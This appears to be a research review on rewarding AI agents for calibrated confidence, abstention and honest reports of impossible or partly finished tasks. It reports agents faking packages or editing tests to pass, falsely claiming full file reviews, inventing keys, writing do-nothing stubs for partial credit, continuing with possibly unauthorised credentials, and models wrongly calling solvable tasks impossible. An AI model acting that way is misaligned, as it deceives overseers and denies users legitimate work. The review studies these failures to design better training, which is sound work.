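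After training for correctness alone, the model's stated confidence was useless for deciding when to abstain. Its AUROC was 0.50, so a confidence threshold would withhold right and wrong answers at the same rate. RLCR made the confidence informative but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. On unfamiliar question sets, the confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, so a 75% threshold would not guarantee that three quarters of the released answers were right.

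The reward reduced calibration error more than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without the analysis had an error of 0.09 and used 113 tokens per answer instead of 249.

On mathematics, RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged (72.7% against 72.9%). Training first on 500 written analyses lowered the error to 0.08, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that training for accuracy and training for calibration can change a model's parameters in conflicting directions, and proposes optimising the two separately.

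### An average over every threshold

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, reached the same reward from a different starting point. They first drew a random threshold t for each question, stated it in the prompt and applied the matching penalty, t/(1 − t). The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, abstained about equally often at every threshold, including t = 0, where it should always have guessed.

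They then had the model state a confidence q without knowing the threshold, and counted it as answering whenever q was at least t. On a scale where a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

right answer: q + (q − q²) = 2q − q²,

wrong answer: −q + (q − q²) = −q².

Both equal Y − (q − Y)², which is RLCR's reward. Training on this reward in effect trains a model for every error penalty at once. Che and colleagues' weight of 2 is equivalent to setting the threshold to zero on a third of the questions, so that every answer counts, and drawing it uniformly at random on the rest.

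Wu and colleagues trained on mathematics and tested on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. They also tried taking confidence from the critic, a network that the training method PPO already uses to predict the reward. In the table, a decision is right if the model gives a correct answer or withholds a wrong one. The last column is the logarithm of how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves, averaged over all thresholds.

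| Model | Accuracy without abstaining | AUROC | Right decisions at a 50% threshold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, correctness reward | 36.1% | 0.79 | 38.8% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B, Brier and correctness | 39.5% | 0.90 | 78.2% | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-4B, critic | 38.7% | 0.88 | 79.7% | 1.20 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.71 | 71.8% | 0.21 |

Wu and colleagues say that their small model surpasses frontier models in quantifying uncertainty, based on a gain that compares each model only with itself. A gain of 0.80, in natural logarithms, means that the small model goes from about 0.65 right answers per wrong one to about 1.5. GPT-5 gives 2.1 right answers per wrong one without abstaining.

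The skill carried over only partly to SimpleQA's factual questions. AUROC rose from 0.56 before training to 0.70, so the model's confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the model got only 5.8% of the questions right and was still far too confident. At a 50% confidence threshold, it chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 54% of questions, whereas abstaining every time would have been right on 94%. A developer would need to recalibrate the confidence on labelled questions from the new subject before using it.

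The same approach can flag individual steps of an answer. The model rates its confidence in each step, and the training software combines the ratings into one for the whole answer. Multiplying the ratings lets the model stay overconfident about each step, because ten steps rated 80% give a total of only 11%. Taking the lowest rating instead forces the model to find the weakest step. This method separated right steps from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.74 for multiplication.

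### Stopping halfway through an attempt

A model that attempts everything uses tokens on problems it can't solve. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reduces this waste by checking confidence while the model reasons. It trains a probe, a small network that reads the model's internal state, to predict at every token the probability p that the final answer will be right. The software stops the attempt when p falls below the abstention credit a. This applies the answer threshold repeatedly as the model reasons, without changing the model itself.

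They tested two models on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, and set the credit so that the software abandoned 90% of attempts. Phi-3-mini's accuracy on the rest was 64%, compared with 16% without abstention and 34% for the best method that decided at a fixed point. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative.

Reaching these accuracies means losing many right answers. About 38% of the attempts abandoned with Qwen would have ended in a right answer, compared with about 11% for Phi-3. For Qwen, abandoning 90% of attempts makes sense only if a wrong answer is much worse than no answer, or if a stronger solver can take over.

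Davidov and colleagues compared stopping the model midway through an attempt with using a probe that decides before the model writes anything, and so wastes no tokens on the problems it declines. When both methods abandoned 10% of problems, stopping midway saved 63–86% as many tokens as the probe. When both abandoned 90%, it saved 92–95% as many. If the abandoned attempts would otherwise have been of average length, stopping midway would save about 6–9% of all tokens in the first case and 83–86% in the second. On average, abandoned attempts were stopped before their halfway point.

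The rule can make a model quit too soon, because it compares the credit with the chance of success if the model carries on to the end, and leaves out the option of stopping later. Suppose the credit is 0.5 and the chance is 0.4, but the next few lines will reveal whether an idea works, raising the chance to 0.8 or cutting it to 0 with equal probability. Quitting now earns 0.5. Continuing for those few lines and quitting only if the idea fails earns 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 on average. Davidov and colleagues' proofs allow for this loss, which disappears only if a failing attempt cannot recover. An agent diagnosing a fault is often in this position, because it can find out with one quick test whether its idea works.

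### What does stated confidence measure?

Che and colleagues estimated their models' confidence with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal signals after it has read the question. They acknowledge that this probe limited the smaller model's results and that they haven't tested confidence stated in words.

The confidence rating a model writes may measure something other than correctness, according to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026). Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. They learned only afterwards that they could either show each answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by 0.16 AUROC on average. Probabilities calculated from the models' answer tokens showed no such difference.

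In the four models that answered without reasoning first, Kumaran removed from the verbal rating everything the token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted abstention (a median AUROC of 0.64) but was no better than chance at predicting correctness (0.49). In Gemma 4, a probe of the internal state right after the answer predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66.

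A threshold on such a rating would mostly reproduce the model's own tendency to stand by its answer. Kumaran tested existing models, not ones trained with RLCR's reward. That training raised the AUROC for correctness on HotpotQA from 0.54 to 0.69. Kumaran's finding is therefore a reason to train the confidence before relying on it, and to check it against results afterwards.

That training can stall if the model's stated confidence rarely varies. The model samples this confidence, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that training can use only values that occur in the rollouts. In Kumaran's tests, Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of the questions in one set. If every rollout in a group has the same confidence, the Brier term can't make GRPO favor a lower one, just as GRPO can't reinforce abstention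 in a model that never abstains. Che and colleagues' guarantee applies to reported confidence that can vary continuously, so it doesn't cover this case.

### When the attempt itself does harm

A wrong answer does no damage if software withholds it, but an agent can do damage while attempting a task. If the airline agent issues a refund and then reports 40% confidence, it is too late for a confidence threshold to stop the payment. Some work, such as a software patch, can stay in a separate copy until the reported confidence meets the threshold. But the agent has to state its confidence before it makes a payment, sends a message or deletes data.

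Without training, those forecasts are poor. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents for their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% chance of success, which is enough to pass a 75% threshold. Forecasts made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration.

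A developer could train such forecasts by asking the agent for the probability first and then making it attempt the task in a simulator, regardless of its prediction. The developer could then score every forecast and see whether the agent would have succeeded at tasks it would otherwise have declined. The training results for RLCR and the related methods come from factual questions and mathematics, so they don't show whether this would work for agents that use tools.

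## How can impossible tasks teach honesty without making "impossible" the easy answer?

When an agent declines an ordinary task, a grader usually can't tell whether the agent could have done it. A developer can remove this doubt by setting a task that is impossible by design. Any claim of success is then false, and admitting failure is the right response however large or small the penalty for errors. The grader can give the admission full marks without estimating the agent's ability.

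But the model may also learn to call a task impossible whenever it is hard. The risk depends on how many impossible tasks the developer includes, whether the model can recognise them by some irrelevant feature, and how much reward it gets for making the same claim about tasks it could have finished.

### How researchers make a task impossible

The simplest way to create an impossible task is to ask for something that doesn't exist. *WebArena* (2023) tests agents on copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites. One of its tasks is "Tell me the contact number of OneStopShop", but the shop's site doesn't list one. Writing these tasks by hand is slow, and the writer may overlook a way to complete them.

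*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes FeasiGen, a method that automatically makes tasks infeasible by removing tools. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each attempt tasks that come with a fixed list of tools. For each task, FeasiGen finds the tools that every successful run used and removes them, leaving the request unchanged. In the airline example, one agent might look up the booking by name and another by number, but both would have to call the refund tool, so FeasiGen would remove that tool.

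Cheng and colleagues obtained 1,036 infeasible tasks from 2,327 tasks in four existing tests. Annotators checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that 268 (94.7%) were impossible with the remaining tools. In the other 15, some remaining tool could replace the missing one. Rewarding a system for admitting inability would therefore reward a false claim on about one task in twenty.

In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) change the task instead of the tool list. They start from solvable tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, where agents work at a command line, and in the retail part of tau2-bench. Some changes remove a prerequisite, such as when the agent must recover eleven records but only five ever existed. Others make the requirements contradict each other. In a "trap", the obstacle appears only after the agent has started, for instance when it opens an order and finds it belongs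 to someone else.

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) gives agents a software project whose tests need a package the agents cannot legitimately get, for instance because it is on a company's private server. Passing tests usually indicate success, but here they mean the agent must have written a fake package or changed the tests.

### Stopping when a tool is missing

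Cheng and colleagues told nine models to judge before starting whether each task was feasible, and to reply STOP if a necessary tool was missing. The table gives averages over the four tests for five of the models. The last column compares how many tokens a model used when it continued and when it stopped.

| Model | Original tasks completed | Infeasible tasks continued | Tokens, continuing / stopping |
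|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% | 4.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% | 5.0 |

Skill at completing tasks didn't predict skill at stopping when a task was infeasible. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed more of the original tasks than any other model but carried on with more than half of the infeasible ones. Model size doesn't explain the differences either. Larger Qwen3.5 models stopped more often, but the largest Llama 3.1 model stopped less often than the 70-billion-parameter version because it kept suggesting partial answers and alternatives.

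Agents continued on far fewer infeasible tasks when one model planned and another carried out the plan. With Qwen3.5-122B planning for GPT-OSS-120B, the rate was only 2.6%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a planner detects a missing tool sooner because it has to list the tools it needs. But their four main measures don't include how often an agent stops on a task it could have done. A planner that always replied STOP would have a rate of 0%, so the low rate might reflect a greater tendency to stop as well as better detection of missing tools.

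Cheng and colleagues also report that models "successfully" completed many infeasible tasks, 223 in GPT-5.5's case, and suggest that the models had memorised answers from public tests. But these figures can't be counts of correct results. For all nine models and all four tests, they equal the number of tasks the model carried on with, even on tests where the same models failed most of the original, solvable tasks. In the paper's manual check of 100 such cases, the model had stated a final answer without calling any of the required tools in 91.

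Memorisation would still matter for training, because a model asked to find a fact may already know it without the missing search tool. A grader that treats every answer as a fabrication would then penalise a correct answer. Tasks that require an action, such as issuing a refund, are safer because a model can't complete them from memory.

### Noticing the obstacle and carrying on anyway

An agent can recognise that a task is impossible and still not say so. Chen and colleagues give full credit on an impossible task only if the agent identifies the obstacle, invents no result, formally abandons the task and gives the right reason. Before any tuning, GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 impossible Terminal-Bench tasks (84.4%) but met all four conditions in only 26 (40.6%).

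The agent must also write the notice of abandonment itself. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues had the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, write the notice instead. A grader that only looked for the notice would have given the agent credit on 53 of the 64 tasks for notices it had not written.

The same gap appeared outside the laboratory in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's investigation describes an agent that acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued. OpenAI listed persistence on apparently impossible tasks among the patterns that contributed to the incident.

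Matter's logs show how an agent can rationalize breaking an explicit rule. A prompt told agents not to replace a missing package and to report that the setup was impossible. One agent recalled the rule twice, then wrote a fake package and explained, "This is the expected environment setup, not a test workaround." With two existing setup systems, Repo2Run and SetupX, agents usually faked the package, and the systems mostly recorded these runs as successes. A developer who trained an agent on those records would reinforce this behavior.

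To find out what prevents this, Matter built a simpler agent and ran it 16 times under each of several conditions, on two impossible projects. The table shows how many runs passed the tests, which the agent could do only by cheating.

| Instructions and tools | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| Tool for reporting a problem | 16 | 16 |
| General policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
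| General policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| Policy that also forbids replacement packages | 14 | 3 |
| The same extended policy and reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| Direct instruction to stop and explain | 3 | 0 |
| Direct instruction and reporting tool; a report ends the run | 0 | 0 |

Neither model used the reporting tool when adding it was the only change. A rule that named the forbidden act worked much better than a general one, and Qwen also needed a clear way to stop. With only the direct instruction, its 13 honest runs all continued to the 60-step limit. When submitting a report ended the run, 15 of its 16 runs ended that way.

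Matter also included a solvable project, which the agents set up every time and never reported as impossible. That is reassuring, but the project came with a documented procedure that worked, so the result doesn't show whether the same instructions would lead agents to give up on a solvable project that is difficult to set up.

The last row's combination didn't carry over to the older systems unchanged. In SetupX, cheating fell from 15 of 16 runs to 7 when the agent could report a problem by writing a text command, and to 0 when every action, including the report, was a tool call. In Repo2Run, the agent still cheated in 13 of 16 runs even when every action was a tool call. Cheating stopped only when Matter replaced the system's prompt and removed a reminder, repeated at every step, to make the tests pass.

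Matter reviews two other studies that found similar effects. In ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the written specification, an instruction to stop and report the conflict cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on simple tasks. On tasks in whole code repositories, the instruction cut cheating only from 66% to 54%, but letting the agent ask for human help lowered it to 9%. Francesca Gomez tested eight models and found that a policy and a reporting channel together cut cheating from 23.6% to 5.3%, with no detectable loss in completed tasks. When agents reported a defect, they described it correctly 99.4% of the time.

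These are all changes to prompts and tools. They suggest that a training environment should give the agent a recognised way to stop, because the reward can reinforce reporting a problem only if the model sometimes does it.

### When does calling a task impossible pay?

A reward for such reports creates an incentive to make them on other tasks. Let π be the probability that a task is impossible, given what the model can see, and let p be its chance of success if the task is solvable. A correct result scores 1 and a failed attempt 0. Correctly declaring a task impossible scores A, and a false declaration loses D points. On average, trying earns

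(1 − π)p,

and declaring the task impossible earns

πA − (1 − π)D.

Declaring is therefore the better choice when

πA > (1 − π)(p + D).

With A = 1, this happens when π is above the following values.

| Success chance if solvable | No penalty for a false declaration | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47% | 66% |
| 50% | 33% | 60% |
| 10% | 9% | 52% |

If a model isn't penalized for wrongly calling a task impossible, it gains reward by calling its hardest tasks impossible once about one task in eleven really is. With a penalty of 1, it gains only when it is more than 50% sure that a task is impossible, however hard the task is. Calling every hard task impossible then no longer increases its reward if fewer than half of the training tasks are impossible.

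The calculation leaves out a third option, which is to investigate first and then decide. An agent that does this can finish the solvable tasks and still collect the reward on the others. But this works well only if looking for the obstacle reduces the agent's reward very little, so a penalty on effort would encourage it to declare tasks impossible quickly.

When a task has a real obstacle, a very large penalty would also make the model spend longer looking for workarounds, which could include unsafe ones. With D = 9 and p = 0.5, for example, the model should keep trying until it is 90% sure that the task is impossible.

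If impossible tasks have some telltale feature, π is close to 1 whenever the model notices it, and no moderate penalty will stop the model from declaring the task impossible. That is fine when the feature is the obstacle itself, but it might be an artefact of how the developer built the tasks, such as an unusually short tool list or an invented company name. The model would then do well in training without learning to check for obstacles. Matter had to make two of the test projects more realistic after an agent remarked that one looked like a test setup.

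### Benchmarks that an inactive agent can pass

Some published tests already reward agents for doing nothing. An agent that does nothing scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 evaluations on 50 of these tasks, using the same agent software with different models and settings, and at least seven of the results were below 38%. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 54%, but GPT-5 got 30%, o3 got 20% and DeepSeek R1 got 10%. If τ-bench's score had been used as a training reward, a model at o3's level would have earned more reward by doing nothing.

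WebArena had a smaller loophole. The expected answer to requests that can't be fulfilled is "N/A". *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that the language model judging the replies also accepted an empty reply, so an agent that did nothing could pass 4.4% of the tasks.

The same audit found the opposite fault in OSWorld, where agents operate desktop software, and did not report this loophole there. Changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section, which lowered one agent's measured success there by 28 percentage points. In training, a fault like this would punish agents for correct work and make saying early that a task is impossible look better than trying it.

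The audit recommends publishing a do-nothing agent's score alongside the others, so that readers can see how much of a result can be achieved without doing any work. Grading has also changed in later tests. *Web$hell* (2026) describes how WebArena-Verified, a revised version of WebArena, uses a fixed program to check both the final response and the recorded interactions. With such a record, a test could, at least in principle, require an agent to open the relevant page before reporting that the information isn't there.

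*VisualWebArena* (2024), a related test with images, requires the agent to explain why a task is unachievable and compares the explanation with a reference, so an empty reply or a bare "N/A" should fail. But this practice hasn't become standard. *LoWAgent* (2026), a multilingual web test, again requires only "N/A" on unachievable tasks.

An agent that calls every task impossible gains little on a leaderboard if few tasks are unachievable. In VisualWebArena, 46 of 910 tasks are unachievable, so this agent would score about 5% even if it guessed every reason correctly. The same 5% could matter more in training, because answering "N/A" is much easier to learn than a long series of correct clicks. A model that rarely succeeds at anything else may get most of its early rewards from that answer.

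### Matched versions of the same task

Pairing each impossible task with a solvable version of the same request keeps the model from learning that certain subjects or phrasings mean "impossible". Chen and colleagues keep the original solvable task for this purpose. The pairs also show whether an agent has become better at judging feasibility or just gives up more readily.

They used these tasks to improve the harness, including its prompts and stopping rules, without changing the model's parameters. An automated search proposed changes over eight rounds and kept the best version. One search counted only full credit on impossible tasks, and another also counted solved tasks from the solvable set. The table compares each search's starting and final versions on the tasks used for the search.

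| Test | What the search rewarded | Full credit on impossible tasks | Solvable tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Impossible tasks only | 45.3% → 93.8% | not measured |
| Terminal-Bench | Both | 53.1% → 76.6% | 55.8% → 72.1% |
| Retail | Impossible tasks only | 42.2% → 60.9% | not measured |
| Retail | Both | 40.6% → 51.6% | 40.6% → 62.5% |

The search that looked only at impossible tasks produced an agent that did worse on new tasks, although that search had seemed better in both tests. On 32 new solvable retail requests, its agent solved 9, while the starting version had solved 19. On 32 new impossible requests, it earned full credit on 8, the same as the starting version. The agent from the two-sided search still solved 19 of the solvable requests, never wrongly abandoned one, and earned full credit on 10 of the impossible ones. Each agent attempted each task only once,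 so the difference between 8 and 10 means little, but the fall from 19 to 9 is hard to dismiss.

The same problem appeared in a milder form on Terminal-Bench. Over three runs on 45 new solvable tasks, the agent from the one-sided search solved 55.6% and wrongly abandoned 4.4%, while the agent from the two-sided search solved 63.7% and wrongly abandoned 0.7%. Chen and colleagues didn't test either agent on new impossible Terminal-Bench tasks, so the rise to 93.8% may not extend beyond the tasks used in the search.

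Better judgement about feasibility didn't guarantee better behaviour. When asked separately how likely new retail tasks were to be feasible, both tuned agents distinguished feasible tasks from infeasible ones well, with AUROCs of 0.86 for the one-sided search and 0.83 for the two-sided one. Yet the agent from the one-sided search solved less than half as many of the solvable tasks as the agent from the two-sided search.

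Traps remained the hardest. Even under a looser standard that ignored the reason the agent gave, the agent from the two-sided search handled 44% of the Terminal-Bench traps and 24% of the retail ones, compared with at least 65% for obstacles visible from the start. No version handled any of the 11 new retail traps. Rewarding early stopping wouldn't help, because the agent has to begin the work to discover that it can't be finished.

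### Abstain-R1: paying for the missing fact

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) combines matched questions, a penalty for wrongly claiming inability and a bonus for naming the obstacle in one training reward. Its unanswerable questions are clear but lack something essential. One gives an equation for x but no information about y, then asks for x² + y. The model earns the following scores, plus one point for any response in the required format.

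| Question | Response | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Right answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with the right missing information | 1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with no explanation or a wrong one | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |

A second language model compares the explanation with a reference. Saying only "I don't know" earns just 0.3, so the model being trained gets most of the reward by working out what is missing.

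Liang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 worked examples, then used GRPO on a mixture in which about 30% of questions were unanswerable. A model that couldn't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones would have π = 0.3. If it also couldn't name anything missing and there were no penalty, it would gain by abstaining whenever its chance of a right answer was below 13%. With a penalty of 0.5 or 1, such a model would never gain by abstaining.

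The table shows the results on about 2,900 test questions, including versions trained with other penalties or without some components.

| Version | Answerable: right | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: names what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| No penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
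| Penalty of 1 (Abstain-R1) | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| No bonus for the missing fact | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| No worked examples first | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| No unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

The penalty of 1 cut false claims of inability from 36.2% to 20.4%, but it also cut correct abstentions from 82.4% to 68.1%. The gap between the two rates hardly changed (46 points without the penalty and 48 with it), so the penalty mostly made the model abstain less often and did little to help it distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. That ability came from the rest of the training, since the original model had abstained more often on the answerable questions.

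Liang and colleagues conclude that the training preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true compared with the original model. The result is less favourable compared with the model in the last row, which was trained with the same method but without unanswerable questions. That model got 67.5% of the answerable questions right and almost never abstained on them. Adding unanswerable questions to the training led to about ten fewer right answers and about twenty more false claims of inability per hundred answerable questions. If the two models were otherwise equally capable, roughly half of the answers that Abstain-R1 withheld would have been right.

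The bonus for naming the missing fact raised the share of unanswerable questions with a correct explanation from 50.2% to 55.1%, while false claims of inability rose slightly. The worked examples mattered far more. Without them, the model learned to abstain on 65.1% of unanswerable questions but could explain only a few of its abstentions.

The small model gave better explanations than much larger ones. DeepSeek-R1 named the missing fact in 46.5% of the unanswerable questions, although it got 78.6% of the answerable ones right and abstained on only 8.5% of them. Language models graded the explanations in training and in the final test. Liang and colleagues haven't tried the method on agents that use tools.

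Abstain-R1 teaches a model to report that a question has no answer, but its reward penalizes the model for admitting that it doesn't know the answer to an answerable question. On such a question, an honest "I don't know" scores −1 and a wrong answer scores 0, so a model that can't solve it does best by guessing.

A developer can correct this by penalising wrong answers more heavily than false claims of inability. A penalty of D for declining an answerable question is an abstention credit of −D, so the confidence threshold for answering becomes (λ − D)/(1 + λ). With λ = 3 and D = 1, the threshold is 50%, compared with 75% if there were no penalty for declining. The model then has a reason to admit that it cannot answer a hard question, but less reason to claim inability on questions it would usually get right.

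### When nobody knows whether a task is possible

Most real tasks aren't labeled as possible or impossible. We know a task is feasible if some agent has completed it, and we can know it is infeasible from a proof or because someone deliberately changed it to make it so. For many tasks that nobody has solved yet, we know neither. Chen and colleagues separate feasibility, which depends on the task and its environment, from ability, which also depends on the agent. When every rollout fails, BAPO gives the same credit for abstaining whether the task is impossible or the model needs more practice to solve it.

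Even tasks that a researcher has deliberately broken can be solvable. Matter removed a component that the tests needed from each of three real software projects, and SetupX's agent found the correct component in a public source every time. A grader that had labelled these projects impossible would have scored the repairs as fabrication. In a fourth project, the missing item was a secret key with no public copy, and the agent invented a key and changed the test to match it. Test results alone don't distinguish the honest repairs from the fake one, so the grader has to check where the replacement came from.

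FeasiGen's labels have the same weakness when an agent isn't limited to a fixed list of tools. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent might find a substitute for the missing tool, which would make the task feasible.

One option is to treat a task as feasible until there is evidence against it. *CURA* (2026), a monitoring system for agents that operate a computer, checks feasibility before the agent starts. The system lets the agent try if the check hasn't reached a decision after 20 turns, as happened on 14 tasks. The check refused 20 of 27 infeasible tasks and no feasible ones. A correct refusal cost less than one cent, while each infeasible task it missed cost about 37 cents in wasted work. The check is useful because the agent claimed to have completed the task in 64 of its 71 failed attempts.

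Another option is to reward evidence instead of the word "impossible". Even if it is unclear whether a refund is possible, a grader can check whether the agent called the refund tool, whether the tool returned the error the agent reported, and whether the fare rule the agent quoted exists. The grader can then reward a narrower claim, such as "the refund tool returned an error twice", if it is true, without deciding whether some other route would have worked.

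A developer can also ask the agent to reconsider before accepting its answer. When Chen and colleagues did this once in the retail tasks, the agent corrected 57.9% of its wrong judgements about feasibility and reversed only 2.5% of its right ones. The question alone may not fully explain this result, because the agent may have gathered new evidence in the meantime. Asking it to reconsider also made the agent wrongly abandon 3.5% of the solvable tasks it had judged correctly.

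## How should partly finished work be scored?

Agents often finish part of a job before they meet an obstacle, and they may also stop partway without meeting one. The three-way reward has no score for either case. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described an example to Fortune (Nolan, July 2026). A user told Claude Code to go through each of 80 files, flag the problems and fix what it could. The agent replied that all 80 were done and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11.

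### Scoring each file

A grader could score each file separately, giving 1 point if it verifies that the agent reviewed the file, −1 if the agent falsely claims to have reviewed it, and 0 if the agent says it didn't review it. The final score is the average over all 80 files. This scheme and its arithmetic are an illustration and don't come from Russell or Fortune. The arithmetic counts the 11 opened files as reviewed, which is generous because the agent may have opened some without reviewing them.

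| Work and report | Calculation | Score per file | Score if the grader trusts the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 files reviewed, 80 claimed | 80/80 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 opened, 69 declared undone | 11/80 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 11 opened, 80 claimed | (11 − 69)/80 | −0.725 | 1 |

A grader that accepts a model's report without checking it gives full marks to a false claim that the work is finished, and training on those marks can teach the model to write reassuring text. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what software tools will return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge model without making the predictions more accurate.

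The grader also needs a rule for files that the report doesn't mention. When Smyth and colleagues asked models to review files, Grok 4.6 left 82 of 100 reviews incomplete. It explicitly claimed full coverage in only 8 of those and didn't mention the gap in 54. Claude Opus 5 always mentioned the gap, but it made a false claim in 36 of its 61 incomplete reviews. Penalizing only explicit false claims would hardly affect Grok and might teach other models to be vague. Counting every unmentioned file as one the model claimed to have reviewed would also penalize silence about skipped files.

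Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read something from every file. A developer could use planted defects in training too, and count a file as reviewed only if the agent reports its defect.

### Checking five files out of eighty

If people do the checking, they may have time for only a few files. A grader who picks five of the 80 files at random misses the falsehood only if all five are among the 11 that the agent opened. There are 462 ways to choose five files from 11 and 24,040,016 ways to choose five from 80, so this happens about once in 52,000 times.

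Small lies are much harder to catch. If the agent skipped one file and claimed all 80, a check of five files misses the false claim 94% of the time. If the grader gives full credit for every claim it doesn't check, a false claim about one file earns a point 15 times out of 16 and loses a point the other time, for an average of 0.875. An honest admission earns 0, so the penalty would have to exceed 15 points to make honesty the better choice.

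The grader can avoid such a large penalty by ignoring the files it didn't check and averaging the scores of the five it did. The expected score is then the same as if it had checked all 80: 0.14 for the honest report and −0.725 for the false one. But individual scores vary more. In 47% of cases, the sample contains none of the 11 opened files, and the honest report scores 0. The agent must also finish its report before it can find out which files the grader will check.

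### Earning partial credit without doing the job

Scoring each file removes the reason to lie about the other 69, but it may not give the agent enough reason to review them. Each reviewed file adds 1/80 of a point, or 0.0125. If the reward deducts 0.005 points for the effort of reading a short file and 0.02 for a long one, the agent scores best by reviewing the short files and admitting that it skipped the rest. The developer can correct this by giving long files more points, if someone can judge in advance how much work each file takes.

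An agent that writes its own to-do list and earns credit for each item can raise its score by splitting one easy job into ten, so the developer should fix the list of parts before the attempt starts. *T1* (2026), which trains an agent to work at a command line, rewards it for the number of tests passed, divided by a fixed number so that other attempts can't change the scale of the reward. Its main defence is to reject tasks before training if they have shortcuts, leaked tests or checks too weak to show that the agent did the work.

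Credit for a first step can also teach a model to produce stubs, programs that run but do nothing useful. *Agnostics* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to write programs in Lua, with a reward of 1 for passing every test. Two other runs also gave 0.2 to a program that finished without an error but printed the wrong output. The model solved 24.8% of test problems when trained without this partial credit, and 13.3% and 15.6% in the two runs with it. The models trained with partial credit often labeled their answer a "draft" and submitted a program that ignored the problem, for example by printing "0".

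This is unsurprising given how the programs are scored. A stub scores 0.2, while a real attempt scores 1 if it is right, 0.2 if it runs but is wrong and 0 if it crashes. The stub therefore has the higher average score whenever real attempts crash more than four times as often as they succeed. GRPO can make the incentive stronger. If seven programs in a group of eight crash and the other is a stub that prints "0", the stub's advantage is +2.65, the same as a correct program would get in its place.

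*SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses a more generous scale, on which any program that runs and prints something earns 0.6 even if it passes no tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) gives credit when a program prints messages showing that it has completed steps such as loading the data and training the model. A separate copy of the language model inserts the commands that print these messages, because the agent could otherwise print them without doing the steps.

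### When easy points make up for a missing essential

When no program can check the work, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model marks one by one. The reward is usually the weighted sum of the marks. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studied the effect of this reward on medical advice by training Qwen3-4B with GRPO and measuring coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer clearly states that the patient needs emergency care.

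| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of all criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that cancels its credit | 35.0 | 36.8 |

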